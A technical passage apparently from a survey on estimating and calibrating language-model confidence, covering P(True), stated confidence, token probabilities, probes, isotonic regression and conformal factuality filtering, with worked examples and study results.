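A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. P(True), a score that Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses these probabilities. The developer shows the model the question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability the model gives to "True". A model may answer "True" for two claims but give that answer a probability of 0.97 for one and 0.55 for the other. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) labels "True" as option A and reads the probability of the token "A" from the 20 most likely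 tokens that the provider returns. Moon asks twice, with the options in both orders, and averages the results, because a model may favour one letter regardless of what it stands for. For long answers, *LoVeC* (2025) shows the model one sentence at a time, with the paragraph it comes from.

P(True) takes one short extra call per claim, or two if the developer repeats it with the options swapped, and it works only where the provider reveals token probabilities. The raw scores can be far too high or too low, depending on the model. For one of Moon's SmolLM3 checkpoints, the average P(True) was 28 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek Flash's scores were too low, averaging 78% on questions it got right 91% of the time. They worked without token probabilities,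 so their version of P(True) is a number the model writes in a second call.

Stated confidence is simpler still. The model writes a number, usually from 0 to 100, or picks a phrase such as "almost certain" from a list. This works with any model and needs no extra call if the confidence is in the same reply as the answer. Stated confidence is usually too high, as in Moon's checkpoints. It also depends on how the request is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for its confidence again with equivalent prompts, one of which asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. The change in wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8.

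A third method samples several more answers to the same question and counts how often the original claim recurs. *LoVeC* describes a version with ten extra answers, compared sentence by sentence. This method takes the most compute, since every extra answer is a full generation. It also fails when the model has learned something false and repeats it. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers per question, and all three agreed with the original for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. With three samples, the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a user who asks for 0.7 and one who asks for 0.95 get the same answers.

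Developers can also use the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which the confidence in an answer with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_L$ is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{L} P(a_i \mid \text{question, reasoning, } a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}).$$

The score needs no extra call, though again it needs access to the probabilities. Its main weakness is that it reflects the model's confidence in the wording as well as in the fact. An answer of two tokens with a probability of 0.9 each scores 0.81, and a five-token phrasing of the same fact, with the same probability per token, scores 0.59. Averaging over the tokens removes the effect of length, but the score is still low when the model puts most of its probability on one fact and splits it between two ways of writing that fact. Models that reason at length before answering raise another problem, because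 the reasoning may already have determined the answer by the time the model writes it. In the two reasoning models Moon tested, the average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

The fifth method trains a classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses long texts written in response to prompts about topics, celebrities, citations and court cases. A second model with web search checks the names and other entities in each text, and the probe learns to predict the verdicts from the activations. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation to each answer. But it requires access to the model's internals and a large set of checked text for each model, and it also learns the checker's mistakes.

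### How well each score separates true from false

Researchers usually measure how well confidence scores separate true claims from false ones with the AUROC, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random scores get 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compares several scores on long answers. It measures agreement with semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. It also tests two scores based on token probabilities. Token entropy is high when many next tokens are plausible, and perplexity is high when the chosen tokens were improbable. The table lists its results alongside those of two 2026 studies on short questions.

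| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, long answers | Llama 3.3 70B, long answers | DeepSeek Flash, trivia | Claude Sonnet 5, trivia | Moon's 12 checkpoints, short questions (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | – | – | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence | – | – | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.79 | – |
| Token entropy | 0.73 | 0.74 | – | – | – |
| Perplexity | 0.75 | 0.73 | – | – | – |
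| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.89 | – | – | – |
| Probe with added trainable weights | 0.90 | 0.93 | – | – | – |

On long answers, the probes did much better than every other method in the comparison. They also did well on three other open models, where the simple linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.87. However, the comparison is incomplete because the table has no long-answer figures for P(True) or stated confidence, which both did well on short questions.

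Meyer and colleagues ran a small test of stated confidence on longer text. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. The researchers could determine from Wikipedia whether 88 of the 100 claims were true or false. The AUROC was 0.88, about as good as a linear probe's, but that estimate is based on only five false claims. Confidence averaged 0.92 for the true claims and 0.83 for the false ones, so a program that applied a requested level of 0.8 directly to these scores would let a typical false claim through.

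Each model also made only eight or nine errors on the 99 trivia questions, too few for the difference between 0.96 and 0.94 to be meaningful. The gap between these scores and the score for agreement is larger and appears in both models. Averaging stated confidence with agreement did not reliably improve the score.

The results for token probabilities vary the most. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* reports AUCs of 0.47 to 0.51 for token entropy on three datasets with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is no better than guessing. But on the four-option questions of Kumaran and colleagues, the probability of the chosen option had an AUC of 0.90 for GPT-4o and only 0.62 for Gemma 3 27B. A probe on Gemma's activations just before it answered did no better, at 0.59. In all four models they tested, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones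 better than stated confidence did. A developer therefore has to compare candidate scores on the system's own model and the kind of question it will face, rather than rely on the literature alone.

### Ranking and calibration

Confidence scores can rank claims well but have the wrong values, which is easy to correct. They can also rank claims in the wrong order, which is harder to correct.

Suppose that 70 of 100 claims are true and a user asks for 0.8. A scorer that gives every claim 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but the program removes all 100 claims. A sharper scorer gives 0.95 to 60 claims, of which 57 are true, and 0.325 to the other 40, of which 13 are true. It is also perfectly calibrated, and the user receives 57 of the 70 true claims and only 3 of the 30 false ones. If this scorer inflated the two groups' scores to 0.99 and 0.85, all 100 claims would pass and 30% of what the user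 received would be false. The AUROC would still be 0.86, because the order of the claims would be the same.

By checking a sample of claims, the developer could find that those scored 0.85 are right only a third of the time, and correct the scores. Checking would not fix the scorer that gives every claim 0.7, because its scores don't distinguish one claim from another. How well the scores rank claims therefore determines how much true information remains at a given level of reliability, while whether the user gets the level they requested depends on calibration.

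Real scores show the same contrast. In tests by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash's P(True) scores differed from its observed accuracy by 13 percentage points on average, while scores based on agreement between samples differed from it by only 6, so the agreement scores look more trustworthy if used uncorrected. But P(True) ranked the answers far better (0.92 against 0.77), so a developer with some checked answers should prefer P(True) and use those answers to correct its scores.

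### Correcting the scores

Moon makes this correction with isotonic regression. The method replaces each raw score with the accuracy observed for claims with similar scores, on the condition that a higher raw score never receives a lower corrected one. It needs a calibration set, such as these 12 invented claims:

| Raw score | Correct? | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | no | 0 |
| 0.60 | no | 0 |
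| 0.70 | yes | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.33 |
| 0.85 | no | 0.33 |
| 0.88 | yes | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.67 |
| 0.93 | no | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | yes | 1 |
| 0.97 | yes | 1 |
| 0.98 | yes | 1 |
| 0.99 | yes | 1 |

The procedure sorts the claims by raw score and gives each a starting value of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. It then works up from the lowest score. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two and gives both their average.

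The claims at 0.50 and 0.60 both have a value of 0, so they stay as they are. The claim at 0.70 has a value of 1 and the next has 0, which breaks the rule, so the two merge with a value of 0.5. That is still higher than the 0 at 0.85, so the claim at 0.85 joins them and all three take a value of 0.33. The next break is between 0.90 and 0.93, which merge with a value of 0.5. The claim at 0.88 has a higher value, 1, so it joins them and all three take a value of 0.67. The last four claims are all correct and keep a value of 1.

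Suppose a user asks for 0.8. With the raw scores, nine claims pass, but only six (67%) are correct. With the corrected scores, only the four claims with raw scores of 0.95 or more pass. If the user asks for 0.6 instead, the corrected scores let seven claims through, six of them correct. When a new claim arrives with a raw score of 0.91, which falls between 0.90 and 0.93, the program gives it a 67% chance of being correct.

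The top group shows the danger of a small calibration set. All four of its claims were correct, but that doesn't establish that such claims are always correct. The program would still show such claims to a user who asked for 0.99. Moon therefore required at least 30 items in each group for some of his experiments. Even with 30, if the true accuracy is 0.9, the observed accuracy will typically be off by 5 or 6 percentage points, which matters to a user choosing between 0.9 and 0.95.

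Kumaran and colleagues used a simpler correction called temperature scaling, which divides the values behind the model's probabilities by a single constant. The best constant for GPT-4o was 4.1, so its raw probabilities were much too extreme. In a choice between two options, dividing by 4.1 turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.75. Because the method fits only one constant, it is less likely to overfit a small sample, but it can't correct scores that are too high in one range and too low in another. Neither method improves the ranking of claims. Temperature scaling left GPT-4o's AUROC unchanged, and isotonic regression either preserves the order of two claims or ties them.

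Both corrections also depend on accurate marking. When Meyer and colleagues marked trivia answers by matching them against a list of accepted answers, DeepSeek Flash appeared to be right 86% of the time. After they checked every apparent error by hand and dropped one disputed question, the figure rose to 91%. In the biographies, a model marked 20 claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, and the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts. When the marker counts a correct answer as wrong, the model looks overconfident, so the correction would lower scores that were already right, and users would lose true claims.

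### Moon's external threshold

Moon combined these methods on the same 500 questions and 12 checkpoints he had used to test prompting. He told each model never to abstain, asked it for P(True), and corrected the scores by isotonic regression. He split the questions into five parts and fitted the correction for each part on the other four, so that no question's own answer key was used to correct its score. A program then gave the answer only if the corrected score was above *t*. The table compares this external threshold with his "I abstain" prompt. The last column is calculated from his figures and the models' 47% accuracy when they had to answer everything.

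| *t* | Answered, external threshold | Accuracy | Answered, prompt only | Accuracy | Share of all correct answers that the external threshold kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 0.71 | 7% | 0.82 | about 68% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 0.82 | 9% | 0.84 | about 29% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 0.89 | 8% | 0.81 | about 8% |

Unlike changing the reliability level in the prompt, changing the external threshold has an effect. As the user raises it, coverage falls and the answers become more accurate. At 0.5 and 0.75, the answers were more accurate than required. At 0.9, they fell just short, though this result is based on only about 20 answers per checkpoint (4% of 500 questions).

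The last column shows the effect of imperfect ranking. A score that ranked answers perfectly would keep every correct answer at every level. P(True), with an average AUROC of 0.75 in these models, kept about two thirds of them at 0.5 and less than a tenth at 0.9, and better calibration wouldn't recover the rest.

Under the scoring rule, the external threshold scored clearly higher than the prompt only at 0.5, by 0.067 points per question. At 0.75 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and at 0.9 both methods scored within 0.01 points of a model that always declines. Moon also compared accuracy on the few questions the prompted models answered with accuracy on an equal number selected by P(True), and found no clear difference. The gain at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions rather than from selecting them better.

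These results are close to a best case because the calibration questions came from the same two datasets as the test questions. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, with the external threshold at 0.75, the model answered 29% of the questions and scored 0.066 points per question less than it would have by always declining. By the formula in the previous section, only about 52% of those answers were correct, well short of the 75% a user would have asked for. The prompt that named "I abstain" did better. The error was harmless when Moon fitted the correction on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA. The model then answered only 11% of the questions at 0.75, and close to 90% of its answers were correct.

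The correction never changes the order of the answers, so the failure lies in where the program sets the threshold. Answers with a raw score that corresponded to 75% accuracy on TriviaQA were much less accurate on PopQA. Moon notes that the two datasets differ in topic, difficulty and popularity, so his test can't show which of these was responsible. A developer who calibrates on easy questions and then receives hard ones will promise more accuracy than users get, and the scores won't reveal the error. Developers can guard against this by checking answers to a sample of users' actual questions, and by repeating the check when the questions change.

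Calibration need not require many checked answers. For the final OLMo 3 model, Moon drew calibration questions from a separate part of TriviaQA and tested on both datasets. At a threshold of 0.75, with a penalty of 3 points per error, the model lost 0.042 points per question with 100 labelled questions, but gained 0.023 with 200 and 0.036 with all 2,540. Without correction, it lost 0.887. For this model and threshold, 200 labels therefore gave nearly two thirds of the gain from the full set. At a threshold of 0.9, the model scored slightly below always declining, even with all 2,540 labels.

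### Scoring the knowledge before the answer

All the methods so far score an existing answer. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) proposes Chain-of-Self-Questioning, which scores the model's confidence in the required knowledge before it answers. The model lists the pieces of information needed to answer, then rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1 in a second call. The system averages the ratings and declines if the average is below a threshold. Otherwise, a third call produces the answer, using only the pieces that the model accepted. The procedure needs no training, token probabilities or labelled data, but an answer takes three calls instead of one.

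Şenol tested it on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, with the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. When the models reasoned step by step and had to answer every question, they were right 86.9% of the time. With the threshold at 0.9, they answered 87.6% of the questions and were right on 89.7% of those. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, and every model improved.

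However, the threshold gave users little control. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7% and raised accuracy only from 88.5% to 88.8%, because the ratings bunched near the top of the scale, as stated confidences usually do. Only the step to 0.9 had a visible effect. Of the questions the models declined at 0.9, they got 69% right when they had to answer. The other 31% were errors avoided, compared with 13% if questions were declined at random, but the user still loses about two correct answers for every error avoided.

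The average can also hide a low rating. If an answer depends on three facts rated 1, 1 and 0.7, the average is 0.9 and the question passes, although the answer is no more certain than its weakest fact. To address this, one variant also declines if any critical piece is rated below 0.4 or if the critical pieces average less than 0.65. At a threshold of 0.9, it answered 86.5% of the questions with almost the same accuracy, so the extra checks made little difference on this test.

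Şenol states that the threshold is an operating setting, not a calibrated probability. In a second test, on 300 open-ended questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, five of the models answered 83% of the questions at a threshold of 0.9 and were right on 67% of those. That was better than the 59% they got right without the procedure, but a user who took 0.9 to mean 90% accuracy would have been badly misled. On TruthfulQA, 0.9 matched the 89.7% result largely by coincidence, since the models were already right on 87% of those questions. A developer could correct the averages with isotonic regression, but because the ratings are bunched so tightly, the user would have only a few distinct levels to choose from.

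## Removing claims until a guaranteed level is met

Each corrected score applies to one claim, but the no-error reading concerns the whole answer. A program could multiply the corrected scores to estimate the chance that an answer contains no false claim, but the estimate would only be as accurate as the scores. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, does not need this estimate. It deletes the least certain claims from an answer, using questions with checked answers to work out how many to delete.

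### The procedure

The developer first builds a calibration set. For each of $n$ questions, the model writes an answer, a second prompt splits the answer into atomic claims, and one of the methods from the previous section gives each claim a confidence score. Someone then checks every claim.

Suppose one of these answers has five claims. The claims scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 are true, and those scored 0.80 and 0.50 are false. If the program keeps only claims that score above 0.80, two claims remain and both are true. Any lower threshold would also keep the false claim at 0.80. The safe threshold is the lowest one at which every remaining claim is true, so for this answer it is 0.80. The true claim at 0.70 is lost because it scores below a false one. When an answer contains false claims, its safe threshold equals the highest score among them. An answer without false claims has a safe threshold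 of 0 and needs no deletions.

The developer sorts the $n$ safe thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil ,$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the requested level and the brackets mean rounding up. When a new question arrives, the model answers it, the system splits and scores the answer as before, and the program deletes every claim that does not score above the chosen threshold. A final prompt merges the remaining claims into prose.

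The proof takes a few lines. The new answer also has a safe threshold, though nobody knows it. The filtered answer is free of errors exactly when this unknown value is no higher than the chosen threshold. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ questions is equally likely, the unknown value is equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ positions of the sorted list. The chance that it falls in one of the first $k$ positions is

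$$P(\text{no false claim})=\frac{k}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

As long as no two safe thresholds are equal, rounding up raises the true chance above the requested level by less than $1/(n+1)$.

The guarantee does not depend on the scores being calibrated or even sensible. It would hold even with random scores, but the program would delete many true claims to meet it, leaving the user with less information.

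The merging step is a weak point because the guarantee covers the final text only if merging neither adds nor drops a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto assume this, and suggest showing the list of claims next to the text so that users can check. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, point out that a model asked to repair a filtered answer may invent claims again. They sample whole answers instead, an approach the next section covers.

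### Fifty calibration questions

With 50 calibration questions and a requested level of 80%, the position is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, rounded up to 41. Suppose the 41st smallest safe threshold is 0.83. At that threshold, 41 of the 50 calibration answers are free of errors and the other nine keep at least one false claim. The calculation uses 51 because it also counts the new question. The 40th smallest threshold would give only 40 out of 51, or 78.4%, while the 41st gives 80.4%.

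The same sorted list works for every user. A user who asks for 70% gets the 36th smallest threshold, and one who asks for 90% gets the 46th. Neither request needs new labels. Raising the level may remove more claims but never restores any. With 50 questions, the available levels are about 2 percentage points apart.

With 50 questions, a level of 98% uses the 50th threshold, which is the highest. A level of 99% would need a 51st, so the program could guarantee it only by deleting every claim. In general, $n$ questions support a level of at most $n/(n+1)$, which is 98.04% for 50 questions. A guarantee of 99% needs at least 99 questions, and 99.9% needs at least 999. With exactly 99 questions, the threshold for 99% is the highest of all the safe thresholds, so a single confident falsehood or labelling mistake can set it for every user.

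The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. A developer usually draws one set and keeps its threshold, so the true reliability at that threshold may be above or below the requested level. If no two safe thresholds are equal, this reliability follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. With 50 calibration questions and a requested level of 80%, its standard deviation is 5.5 percentage points, and about one calibration set in six gives a true reliability below 75%. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points.

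### Setting a share and how often to reach it

For the share reading, Mohri and Hashimoto describe a variant with two settings, $a$ and $\alpha$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, at least a share $a$ of the remaining claims is correct. For example, a user might ask for 80% of the claims to be correct in 90% of answers. The only change is to the safe threshold, which becomes the lowest threshold such that the share of true claims is at least $a$ there and at every stricter threshold.

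That last condition is there because deleting claims can lower the share of true ones. If an answer has five claims and only the highest-scoring one is false, the full answer is 80% true. Deleting the lowest-scoring claim leaves three true claims out of four, or 75%, and further deletions lower the share to 67%, 50% and finally zero. If the required share is 80%, the safe threshold is the false claim's score, which removes every claim even though the full answer met the requirement.

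Mohri and Hashimoto tried requiring only a certain share of claims to be correct: 0.7 for biographies, 0.9 for search questions and 0.8 for mathematics. They found only small gains over allowing no errors. Part of the reason may be that some answers contain one very confident error.

### The first results

Mohri and Hashimoto ran their experiments on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24. They took the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: people from FActScore, search queries from Natural Questions, and competition problems from MATH. They labelled the claims by hand because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels in earlier studies. Their main confidence score counted how often a claim recurred in five more answers to the same question.

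Without filtering, 25–30% of the biographies had no false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers from 78% to 93%. In mathematics, deleting about a tenth of the claims raised it from 75% to about 90%.

To test the guarantee, the researchers split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring reliability on the other. Average reliability stayed close to the requested level. Results for single splits varied with a standard deviation of about 0.09, partly because each test half had only 25 questions.

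At the 80% level, the filter removed about half of the claims from most biographies, so it was not simply deleting everything about the hard subjects. Sometimes it did delete every claim, as it did for a Colombian high jumper. The merging prompt then had nothing to merge, and the user got a suggestion to try a search engine. In a mathematics problem that asked for $i^5+i^{-25}+i^{45}$, GPT-4 calculated the middle term as $i$ instead of $-i$. The filter could remove that step but not correct it, so the user got a correct but unfinished solution.

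The percentages come from a model that is now old, and a model that makes fewer errors would need fewer claims removed. The guarantee holds for any model, as long as the same model also wrote the calibration answers.

### Easy questions make up for hard ones

The guarantee holds only on average over questions. With a threshold of 0.83, the chemist's biography from the first section could therefore keep seven claims that have a 0.70 chance of all being true, although the user asked for 0.8. In answers about famous people, the filter deletes true claims that a lower threshold would have kept.

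Empty answers also inflate the average, because they count as error-free. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that at high reliability levels the filter often returned nothing useful, even though the models had a reference text containing the information they needed. The researchers therefore also compute reliability over non-empty answers alone. If 80 of 100 answers count as error-free but 40 of those 80 are empty, only 40 of the 60 non-empty answers are error-free, so the reliability for a user who receives a non-empty answer is 67%.

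Statisticians have proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee reliability for each individual question unless it returns something useless, such as an empty answer every time. Each question occurs only once, and checked answers to other questions tell us about it only if we assume that the model is similarly reliable on similar questions. Researchers therefore aim for guarantees that hold within groups of questions.

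### Fitting the threshold to the question

A developer could calibrate each group separately, but each group would then need its own 99 questions to support a level of 99%, and many questions belong to several groups. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) instead fits the threshold as a function of features of the question and answer, such as the topic or how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page.

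They use quantile regression. If $r$ is a calibration question's safe threshold minus the fitted one, then at a level of 0.9 the question adds

$$\ell(r)=\begin{cases}0.9\,r & \text{if } r\ge 0\\ 0.1\,|r| & \text{if } r<0\end{cases}$$

to the total that the regression minimises. A fitted threshold that is too low, which would let a false claim through, costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. If every question has to share one fitted value, the total is smallest when about 90% of the safe thresholds lie at or below it, which is Mohri and Hashimoto's rule. If the features mark groups, the same balance holds within each group.

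The method includes the new question in the fit so that the exchangeability argument still applies. Because the new question's safe threshold is unknown, the method tries different values for it and uses the largest one that does not exceed the fitted threshold. Adding a small random adjustment makes the success rate in each group, averaged over calibration sets, exactly equal to the requested level.

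The team tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people. With a single threshold, the success rate varied with the popularity of the person's Wikipedia page. With the fitted threshold, it stayed at the requested level across all popularity groups. The filter achieved this by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones, so users who ask about obscure people get shorter answers.

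In this experiment, an answer counted as a success if it had at most three false claims. The scores separated true claims from false ones too poorly for a stricter standard. When Cherian and colleagues required zero errors while trying to keep most of the text, the method could rarely guarantee more than a 50% probability of meeting that standard. Allowing a fixed number of errors avoids the difficulty with shares, since deleting claims can never increase the number of false ones.

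Their second method changes the level instead of the threshold. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked how often a person needs a shingles vaccine, and it wrote a short paragraph about age, the number of doses and their timing. Filtering at a fixed 90% level deleted nearly all of it, while the adaptive method kept almost the whole paragraph and gave it a level of 63%. The researchers use separate data to find, for each answer, the strictest level that would keep at least 70% of its claims. They train a regression to predict this level from the features, then calibrate the thresholds at the predicted levels.

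The method guarantees that the levels are accurate for groups of answers, so between 70% and 80% of the answers it labels 70–80% are free of errors. In tests on medical questions, the levels ranged from 50% to 85% and agreed with the observed rates of error-free answers.

This method fixes how much text to keep and reports the resulting reliability, whereas the user wanted to set the reliability. The two approaches could be combined. If a user requests 90% reliability and would get an almost empty reply, the system could offer the fuller answer with its 63% label.

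When users choose their own levels, they may request 95% mainly for hard questions. A threshold calibrated on all questions would then give them less than 95%. The adaptive method can address this by treating the requested level as a feature, so that the guarantee holds among questions with similar levels. A developer would need calibration questions paired with the levels real users requested for them.

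Cherian and colleagues also tried to improve the confidence score by combining four existing scores, with weights chosen to keep as many claims as possible. On the medical questions at a fixed level of 90%, the filter kept 24% of the claims with the recurrence count alone and 39% with the combined score, so most claims were still removed even with the better score. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) reports further gains in the share of claims kept, using scores that combine several models. It filters by the product of the claim scores, much like the multiplication in the first section, and calibrates by group so that the guarantee does not depend on the product being accurate.

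### Returning several answers

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, CVPR 2026) uses the same kind of regression to give a different guarantee. Its method, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), returns a set of complete answers, and the requested level is the probability that at least one of them is correct.

The model answers each question several times, and a separate verifier model scores every answer, with lower scores for better ones. For each calibration question, the researchers record the lowest score among the correct answers, since the threshold must be at least that high to let a correct answer through. They then fit the threshold to a measure of difficulty, which for grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) is the verifier's average score for the sampled answers. Hard questions get a looser threshold so that more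 answers pass, whereas claim filtering gives them a stricter one to keep errors out.

For each method, the table gives the percentage of questions whose set contained a correct answer, the same percentage in the worst difficulty group, and the average number of answers in a set. The model for the two real datasets was Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Synthetic data, 90% requested | GSM8K, 95% requested | TriviaQA, 70% requested |
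|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of top answers for every question | 90.6 / 58.2 / 16.00 | 96.4 / 86.5 / 1.00 | 73.4 / 55.9 / 1.00 |
| One threshold for all questions | 90.2 / 57.4 / 16.71 | 95.1 / 79.9 / 4.73 | 69.5 / 49.3 / 0.90 |
| Fitted threshold without conformal correction | 90.2 / 84.3 / 15.72 | 94.9 / 88.5 / 4.01 | 69.5 / 68.7 / 0.97 |
| CFC | 90.3 / 88.7 / 15.53 | 94.8 / 88.5 / 2.35 | 68.4 / 62.8 / 0.88 |
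| CFC with safety margin | 90.8 / 89.1 / 15.87 | 95.2 / 88.8 / 4.59 | 70.0 / 69.2 / 0.99 |

With a single threshold, the method meets the 90% request overall on the synthetic data but reaches only 57% on the hardest questions, as the table shows. A threshold fitted to question difficulty closes most of that gap. On the real datasets, the fitted threshold does about as well for the worst group without the conformal correction's safety margin as with it, so the benefit there comes mainly from letting the threshold vary with difficulty.

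CFC without the margin falls short of the requested level on TriviaQA. In another test on that dataset, with 80% requested, it reached 76.2% overall and 65.4% in the worse of two groups, no better than a single threshold. On the real datasets, this version drops the answers sampled after the best one, so it returns less than the full set the theorem covers. The version with the margin keeps the full set. It uses a target slightly stricter than the level the user requested, and the difference shrinks as the calibration set grows. Under some technical assumptions, the threshold from a single calibration set then delivers the requested level with high probability. This guards against an unrepresentative calibration set, but the guarantee applies to the average over all questions, not to each group.

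The GSM8K column also raises doubts about whether sets are worth having. The single top answer was correct 96.4% of the time overall and 86.5% in the hardest group. The version with the margin gained about 2 points in that group by returning, on average, 4.59 of the five sampled answers, which leaves the user to find the correct one. Mohri and Hashimoto avoided sets for this reason, arguing that they are difficult to interpret and act on.

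### Questions unlike the calibration set

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, an assumption that can easily fail in a product. Users may move on to new topics or ask harder questions, or the developer may replace the model and keep the old threshold. Moon's corrected scores share this weakness with conformal filtering, and the word "guarantee" makes the failure easier to overlook.

Chen and colleagues tested this with open models on biographies, mathematics and search questions. Reliability fell below the requested level when the calibration data differed from the test data or when the researchers added distracting material. They conclude that calibration data must closely match the conditions of use. They also found that small models trained to judge whether a reference text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as language models asked for their confidence, with less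 than a hundredth of the computation. Using less computation makes it easier to recalibrate when a product's questions change.

Group guarantees protect against changes in the mix of questions, as Cherian and colleagues show. Suppose a single threshold makes 90% of answers error-free on familiar subjects and 60% on obscure ones. If two thirds of the questions are about familiar subjects, the average is 80%. If the proportions reverse, it drops to 70%. A method that delivers 80% in each group still delivers 80% after the change. This protection covers only features that the developer included in the fit, and it requires the questions within each group to stay the same in kind. It fails if the obscure subjects become more obscure, or if the new questions differ in some way that no feature records.

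### Automatic labels

Checking claims by hand is slow, so most studies since 2024 have used a language model to label the calibration set. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare each medical claim with a reference answer, and another language model had written many of those references. A guarantee calibrated this way means that the labeller would find no false claim in the answer. Whether the answer is actually free of errors depends on which mistakes the labeller makes.

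Random mistakes in the calibration labels make the filter stricter. *IntroConformal* (2026) applies claim filtering to a model that describes images, and tests the effect of flipping a random portion of these labels. With 15% flipped, the measured risk fell from 0.054 to below 0.001, but the system abstained on 77% of cases instead of 25%. Most high-scoring claims are true, so random flips among them mostly label true claims as false, and the threshold rises to exclude those claims. *SCOPE* (2026) found the same pattern when language models judged which of two responses was better. With 20% of the labels flipped, many of its configurations accepted almost nothing.

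A labeller that tends to miss errors does the opposite. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) compares automatic labels with human ones on biographies and finds that the automatic labels miss about one unsupported claim in three, so the true reliability may be lower than the reported one. Suppose every faulty answer contains exactly one false claim and the labeller misses a third of them, regardless of the claims' scores. If it finds an error in 20% of the filtered answers, then 30% really have one, and users who asked for 80% reliability get 70%. If every faulty answer instead contains two false claims and the misses are independent, the labeller overlooks only one faulty answer in nine, and users get 77.5%.

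Developers must therefore choose between a few trustworthy labels and many less reliable ones. Fifty hand-checked answers cannot guarantee a level above 98%, and they leave the true reliability uncertain by several points. Thousands of automatic labels nearly remove that uncertainty but introduce the labeller's bias. People can check a sample of the claims the labeller accepted, starting with those with high confidence scores, because missing an error there lowers an answer's safe threshold the most. If the sample shows that the labeller accepts too many false claims, the developer can calibrate at a stricter level than users request. In the case with one false claim per faulty answer, the developer would have to calibrate at about 87% to achieve 80%.

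## Resampling or rewording the answer instead of deleting from it

Deleting one line from a proof can break the argument, whereas a biography still makes sense without one of its dates. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) illustrates this problem with the usual proof that √2 is irrational, in which the claim that $p^2$ is even follows from the previous line, $p^2=2q^2$. If a filter judges each claim separately, it can delete the equation and keep the claim that follows from it. The remaining text then contains no errors but is no longer a valid proof.

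If an answer contains only one fact, deleting that fact leaves the question unanswered, as when a user asks when someone was born and the program deletes the date. A model may also add new errors when it rewrites the remaining claims as fluent prose, as the previous section mentioned. Researchers have tried three ways around these problems: deleting a claim together with everything that depends on it, choosing among several complete answers, and making doubtful claims vaguer.

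### Deleting a claim with everything that rests on it

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, discuss a problem in which the points (2, −5), (*p*, −14), (*p*+2, −17) and (13, *q*) lie on a straight line and the task is to find *p* + *q*. The model's solution has eight steps, and the last two are wrong because of a mistake in solving for *q*. Ordinary deletion removed both wrong steps, but also step 2, which calculates a slope that step 3 uses.

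They therefore set a stricter standard, called coherent factuality, which requires every claim to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and earlier claims. They leave "follow" undefined because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. The background knowledge depends on the question, since a proof can't assume the result it is meant to prove.

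To apply the standard, a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) draws a graph of which claims depend on which. The program gives each claim a risk score, with higher scores for more doubtful claims, and removes those scoring above a threshold. It then removes every claim that depends, directly or indirectly, on a removed one. The table shows this rule applied to the straight-line problem, with invented risk scores and a threshold of 0.3.

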